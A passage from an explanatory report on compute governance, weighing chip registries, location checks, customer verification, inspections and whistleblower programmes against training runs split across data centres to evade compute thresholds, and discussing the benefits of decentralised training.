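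None of these studies documents a developer splitting a run to avoid a compute threshold, and Kryś and colleagues say they are uncertain how likely anyone is to try. The lack of known cases is limited evidence that no one has tried, because a successful attempt would stay hidden, but it is consistent with the weak incentives to evade thresholds under current law.

The known split training runs had purposes other than evading compute limits, and their developers did not hide them. Chinese companies have had a much stronger reason to get around US rules, but smuggling chips and renting them abroad are better documented than split training as ways of doing so.

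### Keeping track of chips

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends four main measures. The ratings below are the paper's judgements of how well each measure would work and how much it would burden people who follow the rules.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
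| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

The paper advises against capping internet speeds, because this would place an extreme burden on everyone else and do little to stop a state.

A chip registry would give each advanced chip an identifier and record its owners from the factory until it is scrapped. Registries are especially useful against training runs split across data centres, which need more chips than centralised ones. Ansari thinks a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, so regulators would have few factories to watch.

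The main weakness of a chip registry is that millions of chips are already in use. Owners would have to declare them, and those who bought smuggled chips would be the least likely to do so. A registry also records only who owns a chip, not what the owner uses it for.

Location checks would help to keep a registry accurate. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip returns an answer that only it can produce. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes puts a limit on the chip's distance:

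maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server receives a chip's answer 2 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip can be at most 300 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

Barnett wants governments to require these checks on new chips and prevent owners from switching them off. If many chips stopped responding, authorities would at least know that something was wrong. But many older chips lack the necessary firmware and will remain useful for years. Governments may also object to a system that lets another country track their chips, and they would object much more strongly if it could also disable them remotely.

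A more ambitious proposal would have each chip count its own operations in a way its owner cannot alter. This would check reported compute directly, wherever the chip was. Ansari says no working prototype exists. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. An international agreement would depend most on mechanisms like this, which are also the furthest from being ready.

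Ansari based his ratings on his own reading of published work and did not survey experts or test any hardware. He argues that the protection does not have to be perfect. To deter companies and criminal groups, it only has to make tampering with a chip cost more than obeying the rules. A state with specialised laboratories could defeat the protection on a few chips, so the aim would be for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find.

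### Checks on customers and clusters

Cloud companies already know a lot about their large customers, because they need the information to bill them and detect fraud. Under a "know your customer" rule, they would also have to verify who is renting large amounts of computing power, who owns the customer and what the work is for.

Ball objected to such rules because a split run could stay below the threshold at every site. The obvious remedy is to add up a customer's use across providers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that cloud companies report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using coded identities to protect customers' privacy. The body would look for jobs that could belong to one training run, total their compute and ask inspectors to examine suspicious cases.

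The paper favours false alarms over missed runs and considers them acceptable because so few companies can afford frontier training. Its method depends on fewer than ten cloud companies being capable of hosting such training, and on all of them being willing to share data across national borders. The paper identifies one kind of split run that would defeat the method, in which the parts need almost no communication. Published low-communication runs were tiny at the time of the analysis, but the methods have improved since. The paper also relies on assumptions about what providers can record and reports no trial with real customers.

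Customer checks cannot detect training on chips a developer owns, or in countries that do not take part. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues thought work on these checks was moving too slowly to deal with the risk. The checks also give governments and cloud companies more information about how people use their computers, which worries civil-liberties advocates and businesses with trade secrets.

The cluster thresholds that governments have adopted or considered are based only on how fast a group of chips can compute. But memory determines how large a model the group can hold, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* therefore recommends that the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues also require registration of any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that this would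 raise the cost of secretly training a model at the EU's threshold by about half, which would make evasion less attractive but still possible.

The paper rates the burden on others as low because ordinary servers fall below the limit. That is true of a server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. But one with eight B200s has 1,440 gigabytes and the computing power of about 18 H100s. It exceeds both the memory and computing limits, so its owner would have to register it. Unless regulators raised the limits, they would soon be keeping records on thousands of universities and small businesses, but higher limits would allow larger unregistered sites.

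### Inspectors and insiders

With today's technology, inspectors can visit a data centre, check whether its chips match the registry, and ask to see records of what the chips have been doing. The precedent usually cited is nuclear arms control, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's sites up to 18 times a year. Data centre inspections need staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring, and inspectors have to know where to go. If a training run is split across several sites, finding one may expose the others, but the run could continue without that site. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* therefore recommends coordinating inspections across all the suspected sites.

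Whistleblower protection needs no new hardware and could start immediately. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent research calls it an obvious early step for verifying limits on AI research as well. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules. Rahman's paper recommends extending the idea to unauthorised training runs.

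Rewards are least useful against a foreign government, whose employees may face prison and have no safe way to report. They also depend on insiders recognising that something is wrong, and a technician who maintains one small site may not know what it is for.

Better training methods would also weaken all these measures. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a site too small to need registration could eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

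### What decentralised training could offer

Barnett would also restrict research on distributed training if governments decided to halt AI development. That would have a drawback, because the same research helps companies cope with power shortages and hardware failures and may let more people take part in building AI.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues for wider participation in AI training. A few companies control most of the computing power, but it argues that networks of smaller groups could train capable models if each part of the work fitted on consumer hardware. Ball noted in 2024 that most universities had a few hundred GPUs at best, shared among all their researchers. A hundred universities with 300 H100s each would together have 30,000, almost enough for the 10²⁶ FLOP example before any compute penalty.

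Kryś and colleagues agree that shared ownership of AI could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. But they expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt any improvement in decentralised training and still have far more chips. Decentralised training is more likely to give people a wider choice of good models below the frontier. Wider access also means more people could misuse those models.

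Access to private data may be a more distinctive advantage of decentralised training. People and companies hold far more data, including conversations, readings from cars and camera recordings, than developers can find in public. They are often unwilling to hand it over, but each owner could train on its own data and share only changes to the model. Organisations in different countries could work together without moving data across borders. Kryś and colleagues think this could produce models better suited to local needs, but large training runs over the internet have so far mainly been attempts to show that such training is possible.

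Ball's broader objection to strict control is that it resembles the "War on Drugs". He fears it would drive AI development underground, where governments would know less about it. He would rather governments built institutions that can cope with powerful AI, whoever trains it. Barnett answers that some models may be too dangerous for anyone to train. Once such a model exists, its owner can easily copy it and cannot prove to other governments that every copy is gone.
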